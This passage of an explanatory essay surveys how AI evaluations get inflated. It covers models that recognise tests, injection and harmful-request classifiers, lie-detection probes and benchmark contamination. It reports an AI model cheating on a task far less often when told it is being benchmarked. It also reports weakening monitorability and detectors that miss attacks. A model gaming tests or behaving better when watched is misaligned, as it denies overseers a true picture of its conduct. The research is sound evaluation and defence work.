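Anthropic looked for signs of this in its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. cheema (2026) discusses the results in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, a judge model concluded that Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figure for three other recent models was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

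A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and describes it as very tentative.

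If a model behaves better in tests than in use, developers have to rely more on monitoring it after release. Monitoring is also getting harder, according to the UK AI Security Institute's article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than they expected.

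None of this evidence links test recognition to repeated prompts. peralice told the model that it was in a benchmark, so the experiment can't show whether a model would recognize a test from a run of near-identical requests.

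## Safety classifiers tested on data from their training sources

The developer of a safety classifier usually collects the labelled prompts and splits them into training and test sets. Researchers can therefore measure the inflation directly, as with the forest biomass model, by testing the same kind of classifier under two different splits.

Some classifiers read the text of a prompt. Others, called probes, read the activations of the chatbot itself, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing the prompt. A linear probe gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

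score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

The h's are the activations at one point in the model (4,096 of them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B). Training sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ maps the total to a score between 0 and 1. The probe flags a prompt if its score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Probes add little computation because the chatbot computes the activations anyway.

These classifiers are meant to detect harmful requests and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in material an AI agent may read, such as an email, to get the agent to obey it.

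### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Developers often train a classifier on a mixture of public datasets, and a random split puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and test sets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this raises the score. The study combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The datasets included AdvBench and HarmBench, several collections of prompt injections, attempts to get a password out of a chatbot, and harmless material such as emails from Enron.

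Fomin trained linear probes and scored them first by cross-validation with five random folds, then by leave-one-dataset-out. The second method trains a probe on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin counted two datasets with the same set-up as one, which left 17. As before, the AUC is the share of pairs ranked correctly, here pairs of a malicious and a harmless prompt.

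| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUC, random folds | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The Llama probe ranks 0.4% of pairs wrongly with random folds and 8.8% on unseen datasets, so the 8-point gap amounts to 22 times as many mistakes. Random folds are also misleading about which model to use, since Llama comes last of the four with random folds but a close second on unseen datasets.

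Six of the datasets have official test sets, but using them didn't give more realistic scores, because the test prompts came from the same sources as the training data. The table compares the Llama probe's accuracy on these test sets with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

| Dataset | Same source in training | Whole dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (mixed attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
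| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, and deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so its small gap could be due to chance, but the larger gaps are much too big to be. The drop for Enron means that the probe flags over 17% of harmless emails as attacks, up from under 1%.

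### Recognising where a prompt came from

Ploton and colleagues showed that a forest pixel's climate and satellite data reveal roughly where it is. Fomin ran the equivalent check by training a second classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89% of the time using Llama's activations, compared with about 6% for guessing.

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so knowing which dataset a prompt came from is often enough to determine its label. Every Mosscap prompt, for example, is malicious and begins with the same message telling the chatbot to protect a password. A probe that detects this message can label all of Mosscap correctly without learning anything about attacks.

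Given the dataset sizes Fomin lists, a classifier could be right about 90% of the time by identifying only which dataset a prompt came from and always guessing that dataset's more common label. The Llama probe's accuracy on unseen datasets was 82%.

One could object that the gap is then just a product of an odd collection of datasets. Real traffic doesn't arrive in batches that are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a developer with better data might see no gap. Fomin's answer was to look only at datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, where knowing the dataset doesn't settle the label. On five of these, accuracy was 12.5 points higher with random folds than with the dataset left out, and the gap for individual datasets ranged from 3.4 to 22.2 points. (A sixth, BIPIA, is 95% malicious, and including it would raise the average gap to 41.1 points.)

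This largely answers the objection, but a mixed dataset can still have a similar, smaller problem if its compilers took the malicious prompts from one source and the harmless ones from another.

### Which features depend on a single dataset

To see what the probes relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Fomin trained a probe on these features, retrained it with each dataset left out in turn, and calculated each feature's "retention":

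rⱼ = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of feature j without dataset i) / (weight of feature j with all datasets)

A feature that indicates an attack wherever it appears should keep about the same weight whichever dataset is left out, so its retention should be near 1. If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 with all the data to 0.06 without one dataset, its retention is 0.03, and nearly all its apparent value came from that dataset. One of the Llama probe's features had a retention of 0.03.

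Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of each model's 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts for Llama and 22 for Gemma. Llama's count would fall to 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and rise to 28 with 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were much more common in malicious prompts than in harmless ones, so a simpler check would not have flagged them.

Retention is based on the worst case, so it can also be low for a genuine sign of an attack that occurs in only one dataset. When Fomin removed the shortcuts, the probe's average AUC on mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, presumably because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

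### Why the standard fixes failed

Fomin tried seven ways to make a classifier less dependent on its training sources. Four changed how much each dataset, attack category or label counted in training. Another trained the classifier against an adversary trained to predict which dataset each example came from. The best method, which deleted the shortcut features from the Gemma probe, raised accuracy on unseen datasets by 0.7 points.

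For the remaining fix, which was the most informative, Fomin found the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best distinguish the datasets and removed them before training the probe. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. The probe's direction overlapped with the removed ones by 9.2%, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also indicates whether a prompt is malicious, so removing it takes away information the probe needs.

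David and Fomin (2026) later found a partial remedy in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. On unseen datasets, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model that already did well. Calling the classes "A" and "B" in the instruction worked about as well as calling them malicious and benign.

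In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at what probes respond to. They trained each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset. On a randomly held-out fifth of the data, the probes' accuracy was above 98%, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases also exceeded 95% in most cases.

The team then had GPT-4o turn the malicious prompts into harmless ones with the same sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of these as malicious, classifying only 8–37% correctly. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of the harmless prompts, accuracy recovered to 83–100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the malicious datasets.

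These probes caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in malicious datasets they had not been trained on. That is far worse than most of Fomin's results, probably in part because each probe was trained on only one malicious dataset, while Fomin's were trained on many.

### Holding out types of attack

Developers can also hold out every example of one type of attack, whatever its source. Akhi (2026) compared this with a random split in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*. DeBERTa is a small language model that developers often adapt to classify text. Akhi built 5,441 synthetic prompts from a few dozen templates and documents, and labelled them by what each instruction was meant to do, so that a classifier could not infer the label from the instruction's position or from words such as "ignore".

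The classifier correctly labelled every prompt in a random tenth of the training pool that Akhi had held back, but 70.1% of those prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. The second test included three types of attack that were missing from the training data, and its prompts also used new documents and new wording. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, while labelling every prompt as malicious would have scored 66.0%.

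New wording alone did little to reduce detection. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier caught every attack of a familiar type, even though it had never seen those documents or instructions. It missed only attacks of the withheld types. Checking for shared openings alone would therefore not have predicted the drop.

The 75.5% accuracy depends heavily on how many attacks of each type Akhi put in the test. One withheld type, with 300 of the 1,229 prompts, accounted for about nine in ten missed attacks. With 30 of those prompts instead of 300, the same detection rates would have given an accuracy of about 91%. The result shows that a classifier with a perfect score on a random split can fail on a type of attack missing from its training data, but the 25-point gap isn't a general estimate of how much random splits inflate scores.

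Akhi then added 24 examples of the two largest withheld types to the training data. On the remaining attacks of these types and the harmless prompts, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Accuracy also rose when the test attacks used templates that didn't appear among the 24 examples.

But the classifier had mostly learned to treat any unusual format as an attack. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 9% on a new set of harmless prompts in the format of the largest withheld attack type. The main test could not reveal this because it had no harmless prompts in those formats. This is Fomin's single-label problem, except that the prompts sharing one label come from the same attack type rather than the same dataset.

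Three published DeBERTa classifiers scored between 73.0% and 93.6% on the same test. These scores aren't comparable with the new classifier's 75.5%, because Akhi withheld the three attack types only from the new classifier, and the published classifiers' developers may have trained them on similar attacks. The best of the three caught only 37% of 60 human-written injections from a public dataset by the company deepset. Deepset's own classifier, trained on another part of that dataset, caught 98%.

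### Carrying a threshold to new data

A deployed classifier needs a threshold as well as a good ranking, and a threshold set on one dataset may not suit another. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested this with three published prompt-injection detectors, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then kept that threshold for several others. The datasets had no near-duplicates in common.

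The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the dataset. False alarm rates also changed. In one dataset, ProtectAI's detector flagged 40% of harmless documents instead of the intended 1%. The detectors missed 53–84% of attacks even in the dataset used to set the threshold, so the change of data did not cause all of the misses.

Biswas emphasises that the detectors were nearly certain when they missed attacks, giving them an average attack probability of at most 1%. This follows largely from the low thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A detector misses an attack only if the attack's score is below the threshold, so every missed attack had to score below 0.028.

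A detector is well calibrated if, among prompts to which it gives a 10% chance of being an attack, about 10% are attacks. One of Meta's detectors had an average calibration error of 0.06 on a dataset of injections in documents, but 0.91 on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 test items were attacks, so giving every attack a probability near zero could add only about 0.07 to the average error. A calibration score that pools rare attacks with common harmless prompts can therefore look good even when the detector misses nearly all the attacks.

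Biswas also used a general language model as a detector. On one new set of injections, it still ranked examples well, with an AUC of 0.91, but the threshold from the first dataset was wrong for this data, so the detector missed 80% of the injections.

With the usual threshold of 0.5, Fomin's Llama probe caught only 43% of HarmBench prompts when that dataset was left out of training. In later work by David and Fomin, a probe on the same model, without the added instruction, separated HarmBench prompts from a shared pool of harmless ones with an AUC of 0.81. The training data differed, but part of the low detection rate probably came from a badly placed threshold. Fomin's overall AUC may have a similar problem, because it compares scores from 17 separately trained probes as if they were on the same scale.

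### Lie detectors tested on new kinds of lie

Researchers also train probes to detect when a model is lying, which means asserting something that it represents internally as false. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on 80% of a deception dataset and tested on the other 20% had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. A standard probe trained on simple facts, stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest, averaged 0.689 on the same ten datasets. Using the test results to choose the best of many instructions for each dataset raised the average only to 0.797.

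Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, investigated whether such failures mean that the model represents different lies differently. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on two datasets about concealing insider trading and one about deliberately underperforming. Its AUCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606, compared with 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 for a separate probe trained on each target dataset.

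They then reduced the activations to 100 components and searched for those that transferred best. A probe trained on the role-play data with only 8 to 15 of these components performed nearly as well as probes trained on the target data. The role-play data therefore contained enough information to detect the other lies, but ordinary training gave more weight to cues specific to role-play. The search used labelled examples from the target datasets, so it cannot be applied to kinds of lies for which nobody has collected examples.

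*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger model. Probes scored above 0.95 when tested on the domain they were trained on. Those trained on one kind of ordinary true and false statement also did well on the other kinds, but they scored about 0.55, close to chance, on lies told to agree with the user and on true statements from a model asked to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them in cross-validation, but this doesn't show how it would do on a kind of lie that wasn't in its training data.

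Ying and colleagues could predict very accurately how well a probe trained on domain A would do on domain B. They used this measure of similarity between the two domains' probes:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. The measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on domain B. Since the probe trained on B is nearly always right there, a probe that agrees with it must do well too. Evaluators of language models badly need a way to measure the distance between datasets, but this one is little help, because calculating it requires labelled examples from B, which we could use to test the first probe directly.

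Scores can be inflated even when the test covers new subjects, if the training and test data share a prompt template. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect scores for probes trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested on lies about another, such as history. In both the training and test data, all the lies came from prompts that proposed a fiction game, and all the honest answers came from short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the prompt template.

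A cue can even predict the opposite label in a new dataset. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) describes a dataset in which most lies are false claims not to know something. One probe had an AUC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained in the same way on a different layer of the model distinguished lies from honest answers well. A developer without labelled examples of this kind of lie could not have known which layer to choose.

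Scores also depend on the type of model tested. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on models prompted to lie and on models they had trained to conceal something. For three detectors based on activations or word probabilities, median balanced accuracy (0.50 is chance) was 0.81–0.85 on the prompted models and 0.50–0.65 on the trained ones.

The best evidence that probes can transfer comes from *Telling FIBS* by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), who trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 varied families of data. They controlled for length and used equal numbers of honest and dishonest examples. Their best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 at detecting sabotage by AI agents in two simulated workplaces that were not in the training data, slightly better than the strongest language models that monitored the agents' actions.

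Scores on the first workplace were still rising when the team ran out of training data. They increased the number of examples from each family rather than the number of families, so we can't tell how much the variety of families helped. To reduce false alarms in the second workplace, they prompted the probe with a more specific question, which makes that test slightly less independent. Still, a large gap between familiar and unfamiliar data is clearly not inevitable. The probes read much larger models than Fomin's did, and they scored far lower on the smallest models in each model family.

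### Is an unseen dataset too hard a test?

Leave-one-dataset-out testing can produce a score that is too low, because a completely new dataset may be less like the training data than a company's real traffic is. Wadoux and colleagues made the same objection to spatial validation of maps. Fomin accepts that the score can be too low or too high.

If some of the traffic resembles the training sources and the rest resembles an unseen dataset, the expected accuracy is an average of the two scores:

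accuracy in use = s × (accuracy on familiar sources) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on unseen sources)

Here s is the share of familiar traffic. For the jayavibhav dataset, where accuracy was 94.5% on familiar data and 69.1% on unfamiliar data, a share of 80% would give an overall accuracy of 89.4%. None of these studies measured s in a random sample of real traffic, so we don't know where between the two scores a typical classifier falls.

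The objection is strongest for harmless prompts. A company guarding an email assistant can train its classifier on its own users' emails. The 17% false-alarm rate that Fomin found for Enron emails would then be much too high, and a test on newly collected emails would be better than either split.

It is weaker for attacks, because attackers choose what to send and have a reason to avoid resembling known examples. Leaving out a single dataset can also be too easy a test. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together instead of one at a time, accuracy on the two fell from 71% to 45%. The two datasets resemble each other, so leaving out only one had kept similar prompts in the training data. For jailbreaks and for injections in documents, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

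Developers also retrain their classifiers. After Akhi added 24 examples to the training data, the classifier caught nearly all the attacks of two types that had been missing from it. A score on withheld attack types therefore mainly describes how a classifier performs between a new type's first appearance and the next round of training. The score's importance depends on how long that period lasts and how much damage an attacker could do during it.

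## Which blocking strategies carry over to language models

Fomin could leave out one dataset at a time because a linear probe takes little computation to retrain. Blocking and buffering both require retraining with part of the training data held back. But evaluators of large language models usually receive a finished model, can't afford to retrain it and can't see its training corpus.

An evaluator's options depend on their access to the model and its training data. Developers control training, so they can use nearly all of the ecologists' methods, at least on small models or in the last stages of training. Testers who can search a finished model's training corpus, as anyone can with Olmo 3, can't remove anything from it, but they can measure how close each test question is to the text it contains. Outsiders testing a commercial model can do neither, so they need questions that the corpus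 is unlikely to contain.

| Method in ecology | Counterpart for language models | What it requires | What it removes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks by group | Hold out everything from one source, template or code repository | Control of training and a record of each item's origin | Training items that share an origin with the test items | Copies survive under other names |
| Blocks by time | Test on questions written after training ended | The dates of the questions and of the training data | Copies of the questions themselves | Older duplicates exist, or the new questions differ in difficulty |
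| Buffers | Delete training items that are too similar to a test question | Control of training, the corpus and a measure of similarity | Copies and close paraphrases | Distant-looking duplicates remain, or a whole skill disappears |
| Probability sampling | Draw new questions at random from a defined use and keep them private | Access to real requests and people to write the answers | Nothing, because the questions should be as close to the corpus as real requests are | The use changes, or the questions leak |
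| Distance matching | Weight test questions so that their distances to the corpus match those of real requests | The corpus and a sample of real requests | The excess of questions that are too close or too far | The distance measure is wrong, or the test has no distant questions |

### When the tester controls training

Blocking by source is the easiest strategy to carry over to language models, because developers normally know which dataset an item came from. It lowered the AUC of Fomin's probes by 8 to 17 points.

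If a program generated the items, the template is a better block. For example, MuSR contains murder mysteries and stories about assigning people to jobs. A developer who trains a model on the mysteries could test it on the job stories, which would show whether it had learned to reason about long stories or only to solve murder mysteries.

If it is unclear how wide the blocks should be, the approach Roberts and colleagues used with elk also works for text: widen the blocks until the score stops falling. Suppose a model scores 90% when the developer holds out random questions, 82% with whole templates held out, and 70% with whole sources held out. If holding out whole topics also gives 70%, blocking by source is wide enough.

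Benchmark organisers can also block by group, since they control the split even if they don't control training. For example, MLCommons could have put all the variants of a seed prompt, or all of one supplier's prompts, into AILuminate's official set instead of drawing it at random.

For code, the natural block is a repository, the collection of files that makes up one piece of software. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for whether a model has trained on a given repository. The test finds snippets that recur in the repository but are rare elsewhere, shows the model the beginning of each, and counts how often the model produces the exact next word. If a model that had never seen the repository would succeed 10% of the time, it would get 7 or more out of 20 right by luck only about 0.2% of the time.

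The test found signs of the repositories behind two popular bug-fixing benchmarks in every closed model that Wu and colleagues analysed. It is too late to use any of these repositories as a held-out block for those models, so a developer who wants a held-out repository has to reserve it before training. Excluding it by name isn't enough, because other repositories may contain the same code. The test wrongly flagged some repositories created after the training data was collected, and 90% of these false positives came from code reused from older repositories.

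Buffers are harder to carry over because they need a radius, which for text means a similarity cut-off. Spiesberger and colleagues checked how many of the corpus texts most similar to a test question were real duplicates. Above a cosine similarity of 0.8, 60–85% were, but the share fell to nearly zero at the low end of the range they examined. A cut-off of 0.8 would delete mostly real duplicates but miss those with very different wording, while a much lower one would delete mostly harmless text.

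A similarity cut-off could delete a lot of harmless text. Among the 0.1% of texts closest to an MBPP exercise, 40% were duplicates. Deleting the closest 0.1% for each of MBPP's 257 test exercises could remove up to a quarter of the corpus, although many exercises would share the same matches. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that someone train and release a small model that judges whether two items are duplicates, which developers could use instead of a cut-off. Even a perfect judge would leave in other items from the same template, which can also raise the score, as they did for MuSR.

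If a model scores lower after deletion, it may have lost its copies of the answers or the only material that taught it a skill. Deleting the same amount of data at random, as Pohjankukka and colleagues did, shows whether the amount of data matters but not whether the model has lost a skill. To check for a lost skill, the developer also needs to test the retrained model on other tasks that use it.

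Hornung and colleagues add that the training data in each round of a test should be representative of the data used for the final model. The more data a developer deletes, the less the retrained model resembles the one that users will get. Retraining a small model or repeating only the last stage of training saves money, but it also makes the retrained model less like the final one. Repeating only the last stage also leaves in place whatever the model learned from duplicates in earlier stages.

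### When the corpus is visible but the model is fixed

With a finished model, the tester has to apply the buffer to the test set, setting aside questions that are close to the training data, because it is too late to delete the training data that is close to the questions.

The tester can measure each question's distance to the nearest training item, sort the questions into bands by distance and plot the model's accuracy in each band, which avoids choosing a single cut-off. The plot resembles Ploton and colleagues' curve for forest biomass, where accuracy fell as the buffer widened. But they tested the same pixels at every buffer radius, while each band here contains different questions, so accuracy may fall with distance simply because the distant questions are harder.

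This concern is practical because Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in the corpus. The following invented results show how misleading the plot can be.

| | Close to the corpus | Far from the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 64 of 80 right (80%) | 16 of 20 right (80%) |
| Hard questions | 6 of 20 right (30%) | 24 of 80 right (30%) |
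| All questions | 70 of 100 right (70%) | 40 of 100 right (40%) |

Accuracy falls by 30 points with distance, yet closeness to the corpus made no difference to either kind of question. The tester should therefore compare questions of equal difficulty, or fit a formula such as:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × difficulty + c × closeness

Here p is the chance of a right answer, and c measures the effect of closeness after allowing for difficulty. In the invented example, c is zero. The measure of difficulty should come from people, as CodeForces problem ratings do, rather than from other language models. Those models have probably trained on much of the same web, so questions with many duplicates would look easier than they are, and the formula would understate the inflation.

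Even an accurate c doesn't measure inflation alone. Some kinds of problem are common in the corpus because they are basic, and a model, like a student, may be good at them for that reason.

The search also has to be thorough. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded about 1% of Olmo 3's main training data, which took two days on eight high-end graphics processors. At that rate, embedding all of it would take the same machine more than half a year. If a question has one duplicate in the training data, a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including it. With 100 duplicates, the chance of including at least one rises to 63%. Many questions that appear far from the training data will therefore have close matches in the other 99%, which makes the plot flatter than it should be.

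The same distances make a form of distance matching possible. The tester needs a sample of real requests but not their answers, because measuring how far a request is from the corpus takes only its text. Each test question then gets this weight:

weight = (share of real requests in its distance band) / (share of test questions in that band)

Suppose 80% of a benchmark's questions are close to the corpus, and the model gets 90% of the close questions and 60% of the distant ones right. The ordinary score is 84%. If only 30% of real requests are close, the weighted score is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60%, or 69%.

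The weighting makes the score less certain, because a few distant questions count for most of it. A weighted score from 100 questions is about as precise as an unweighted score from 39 questions. Weighting also can't help if a band contains many real requests but no test questions, just as the original method fails when parts of a map are farther from the data than any fold is.

Ecologists have had mixed results with a related approach that weights test points by how densely an area was sampled. Linnenbrink and colleagues report that it considerably over- or underestimated map accuracy for some sampling designs. Distances between texts are less reliable than distances on a map, so weights based on them are best used to check how much a score might change.

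### Questions written after training ended

A tester who can't see the training corpus may still know the model's training cutoff, the date of the newest material in the corpus, and can use questions written later. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps collecting programming problems from three contest sites and records their release dates (*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, 2026), so a tester can pick those published after a model's cutoff.

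Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, do this with mathematics contests, testing models within hours or days of each event. They also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition. The 2024 problems had been online long enough for many models to train on them, but they may have been easier, so the team used human results to adjust for any difference in difficulty. If a model's 2025 score would beat 95% of human contestants, its expected 2024 score is the one that beat 95% of contestants that year.

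Many models did better than expected on the 2024 AIME, often by 10–20 points, and one by about 40. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest whose problems are probably rarer in training data. This makes contamination a better explanation than a general difference between old and new problems. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 10 points is three problems. The number of models showing the excess is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 30 problems. Another caveat is that problems that are easy for people may be hard for models.

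New questions can duplicate old ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for earlier versions of the 2025 problems and found them for eight AIME problems and one HMMT problem. Most of these were among the easier problems, and the team thinks the duplicates didn't affect the overall results.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, found many such duplicates in fact-checking, where a new claim can be settled by facts that are years old. They collected 901 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed in the last quarter of 2025, after the known cutoffs of the models they tested. They asked six models to write a fact-checking article about each claim from memory, and compared its evidence with that in the professionals' article. Between 17% and 29% of the claims counted as potentially contaminated because the model could already produce most of the evidence.

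The models scored up to 11 points higher on these claims, on a measure that gives each type of verdict equal weight. Some of that gap may be because claims about well-known facts are easier to check. The labels are also approximate, since the embedding-based ones agreed with human judgments 76–82% of the time.

Whether these claims should be in the test depends on its purpose. He et al. remove them because they want to measure how well a system finds and weighs new evidence. If a newspaper wants to know how many of next month's claims a system will get right, removing them would make the test too hard, because next month's claims will include similar ones.

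### When scores don't fall after the cutoff

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed that the drop in accuracy after a model's cutoff, which evaluators often treat as a sign of contamination, depends on how the questions are written. They had a language model turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 questions spread over 26 months, then tested eight models on them. On average, accuracy was 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after a model's cutoff than on questions from earlier papers.

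When they blanked out words in the abstracts of some of the same papers, all three models they tested did slightly worse on abstracts from after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. They also had a model reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing the algorithm that solves them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on the newer problems in their original wording, but not in the reworded versions.

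The LiveCodeBench result suggests that GPT-4 and GPT-4o's advantage on older problems depended mostly on the original wording. If they had learned the solutions from semantic duplicates, the advantage should have survived the rewording, since the same algorithms still worked. Both models are old, though, and rewording can also make a problem easier or harder.

Zhang and colleagues stress that the absence of a drop doesn't prove that a test is clean. In a further experiment, they used 40 papers known to be in an open model's training data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 78% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 18% of the rewritten ones. The gap may partly reflect shared wording, but a tester using the rewritten questions would have found little trace of papers that were in the training data.

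Results from other fields also show no consistent drop. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports that scores on the 2025 editions were in several cases about the same as the 2020–2024 average, and that 2026 was not a clear outlier. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can rediscover published scientific findings. An agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini scored 65 on easy tasks from before its cutoff and 42 on later ones, but on medium and hard tasks it did better on the later ones. With only 40 tasks and highly variable scores, the benchmark could easily fail to detect a 10-point effect.

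A new edition of an exam also has the same syllabus and style as the old ones. A model trained on ten years of past papers is in the same position as Olmo 3 was with the unseen murder mysteries. Splitting by date removes copies of the questions, but the model keeps what it has learned about that type of exam.

Dated questions also need constant replacement. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that new test sets quickly end up in training corpora once public. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which tests how well models compress newly published text, cautions that recent publication doesn't by itself make a test set uncontaminated.

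### Filtering or disguising old questions

Wu and colleagues used dates to filter an existing benchmark instead of replacing it. When they found signs that a model had trained on a repository, they checked the repository's code as of the model's training cutoff. If the official fix for a benchmark bug was still there, the model had probably trained on it, so they dropped the task. On open models with known training data, each of these two steps separated contaminated from clean cases with an AUC of around 0.9.

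For most of the ten best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, only 174 of the 500 tasks remained. The top entry's success rate fell from 78.8% to 74.7%. But the remaining tasks were also harder, with 14% taking an engineer one to four hours, compared with 8% of the original tasks. If the entry had kept its original success rate at each difficulty level, it would have scored 76.3% on the remaining tasks, so the harder mix explains 2.5 points of the 4.1-point drop.

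Wu and colleagues emphasise the one-to-four-hour tasks, where the success rates of all ten entries fell by at least a fifth of their original value. The top entry solved 19 of 42 such tasks before filtering and 9 of the 25 that remained; it would have needed about 11 to match its original rate. The ten results are not independent, because the entries were tested on nearly the same few tasks and seven used models from the Claude 4 family.

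The effect of filtering has shrunk over time. It lowered a 2023 model's score by 42.5% in relative terms, compared with 5.2% for a 2025 model. Wu and colleagues interpret this as better generalisation in newer models. Relative figures exaggerate the change somewhat, because the same loss in points is a larger proportion of a weaker model's score.

Another option is to keep the old tasks but disguise them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, reworded the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it does. For example, a class (a template for objects in the code) called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. These changes lowered the success rates of four recent models by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming had the largest effect.

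Disguising code could lower scores by making the code harder to read. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised code containing bugs reported after the models' release. Success rates stayed about the same, although the models needed more steps. The disguise therefore seems to lower scores mainly by hiding something the models remember. However, they may remember the repository rather than the particular bug, and renaming would hide both.

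A model's familiarity with a repository can be a legitimate advantage. A developer who works on Django, one of the public projects in the benchmark, benefits from a model that has memorized its layout, and the ordinary score reflects that benefit. For a company with private code that no model has been trained on, the disguised score better predicts performance.

### Matched and private questions

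A tester can also write new questions to match an old benchmark and compare the two scores. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Hugh Zhang and other researchers published in 2024 to match the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of some model families was up to 13% lower on the new questions. If the questions aren't matched, a lower score could just mean that the new test is harder, which may be why models that did well on GSM8K did poorly on a new Hungarian school exam.

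A matched test detects memory of particular questions but misses any advantage that extends to all questions of the same type. Training Olmo 3 on copies of half of MuSR raised its scores on both halves by about 20 points, leaving them within a point of each other. A tester who treated the second half as a matched fresh test would have found almost no inflation.

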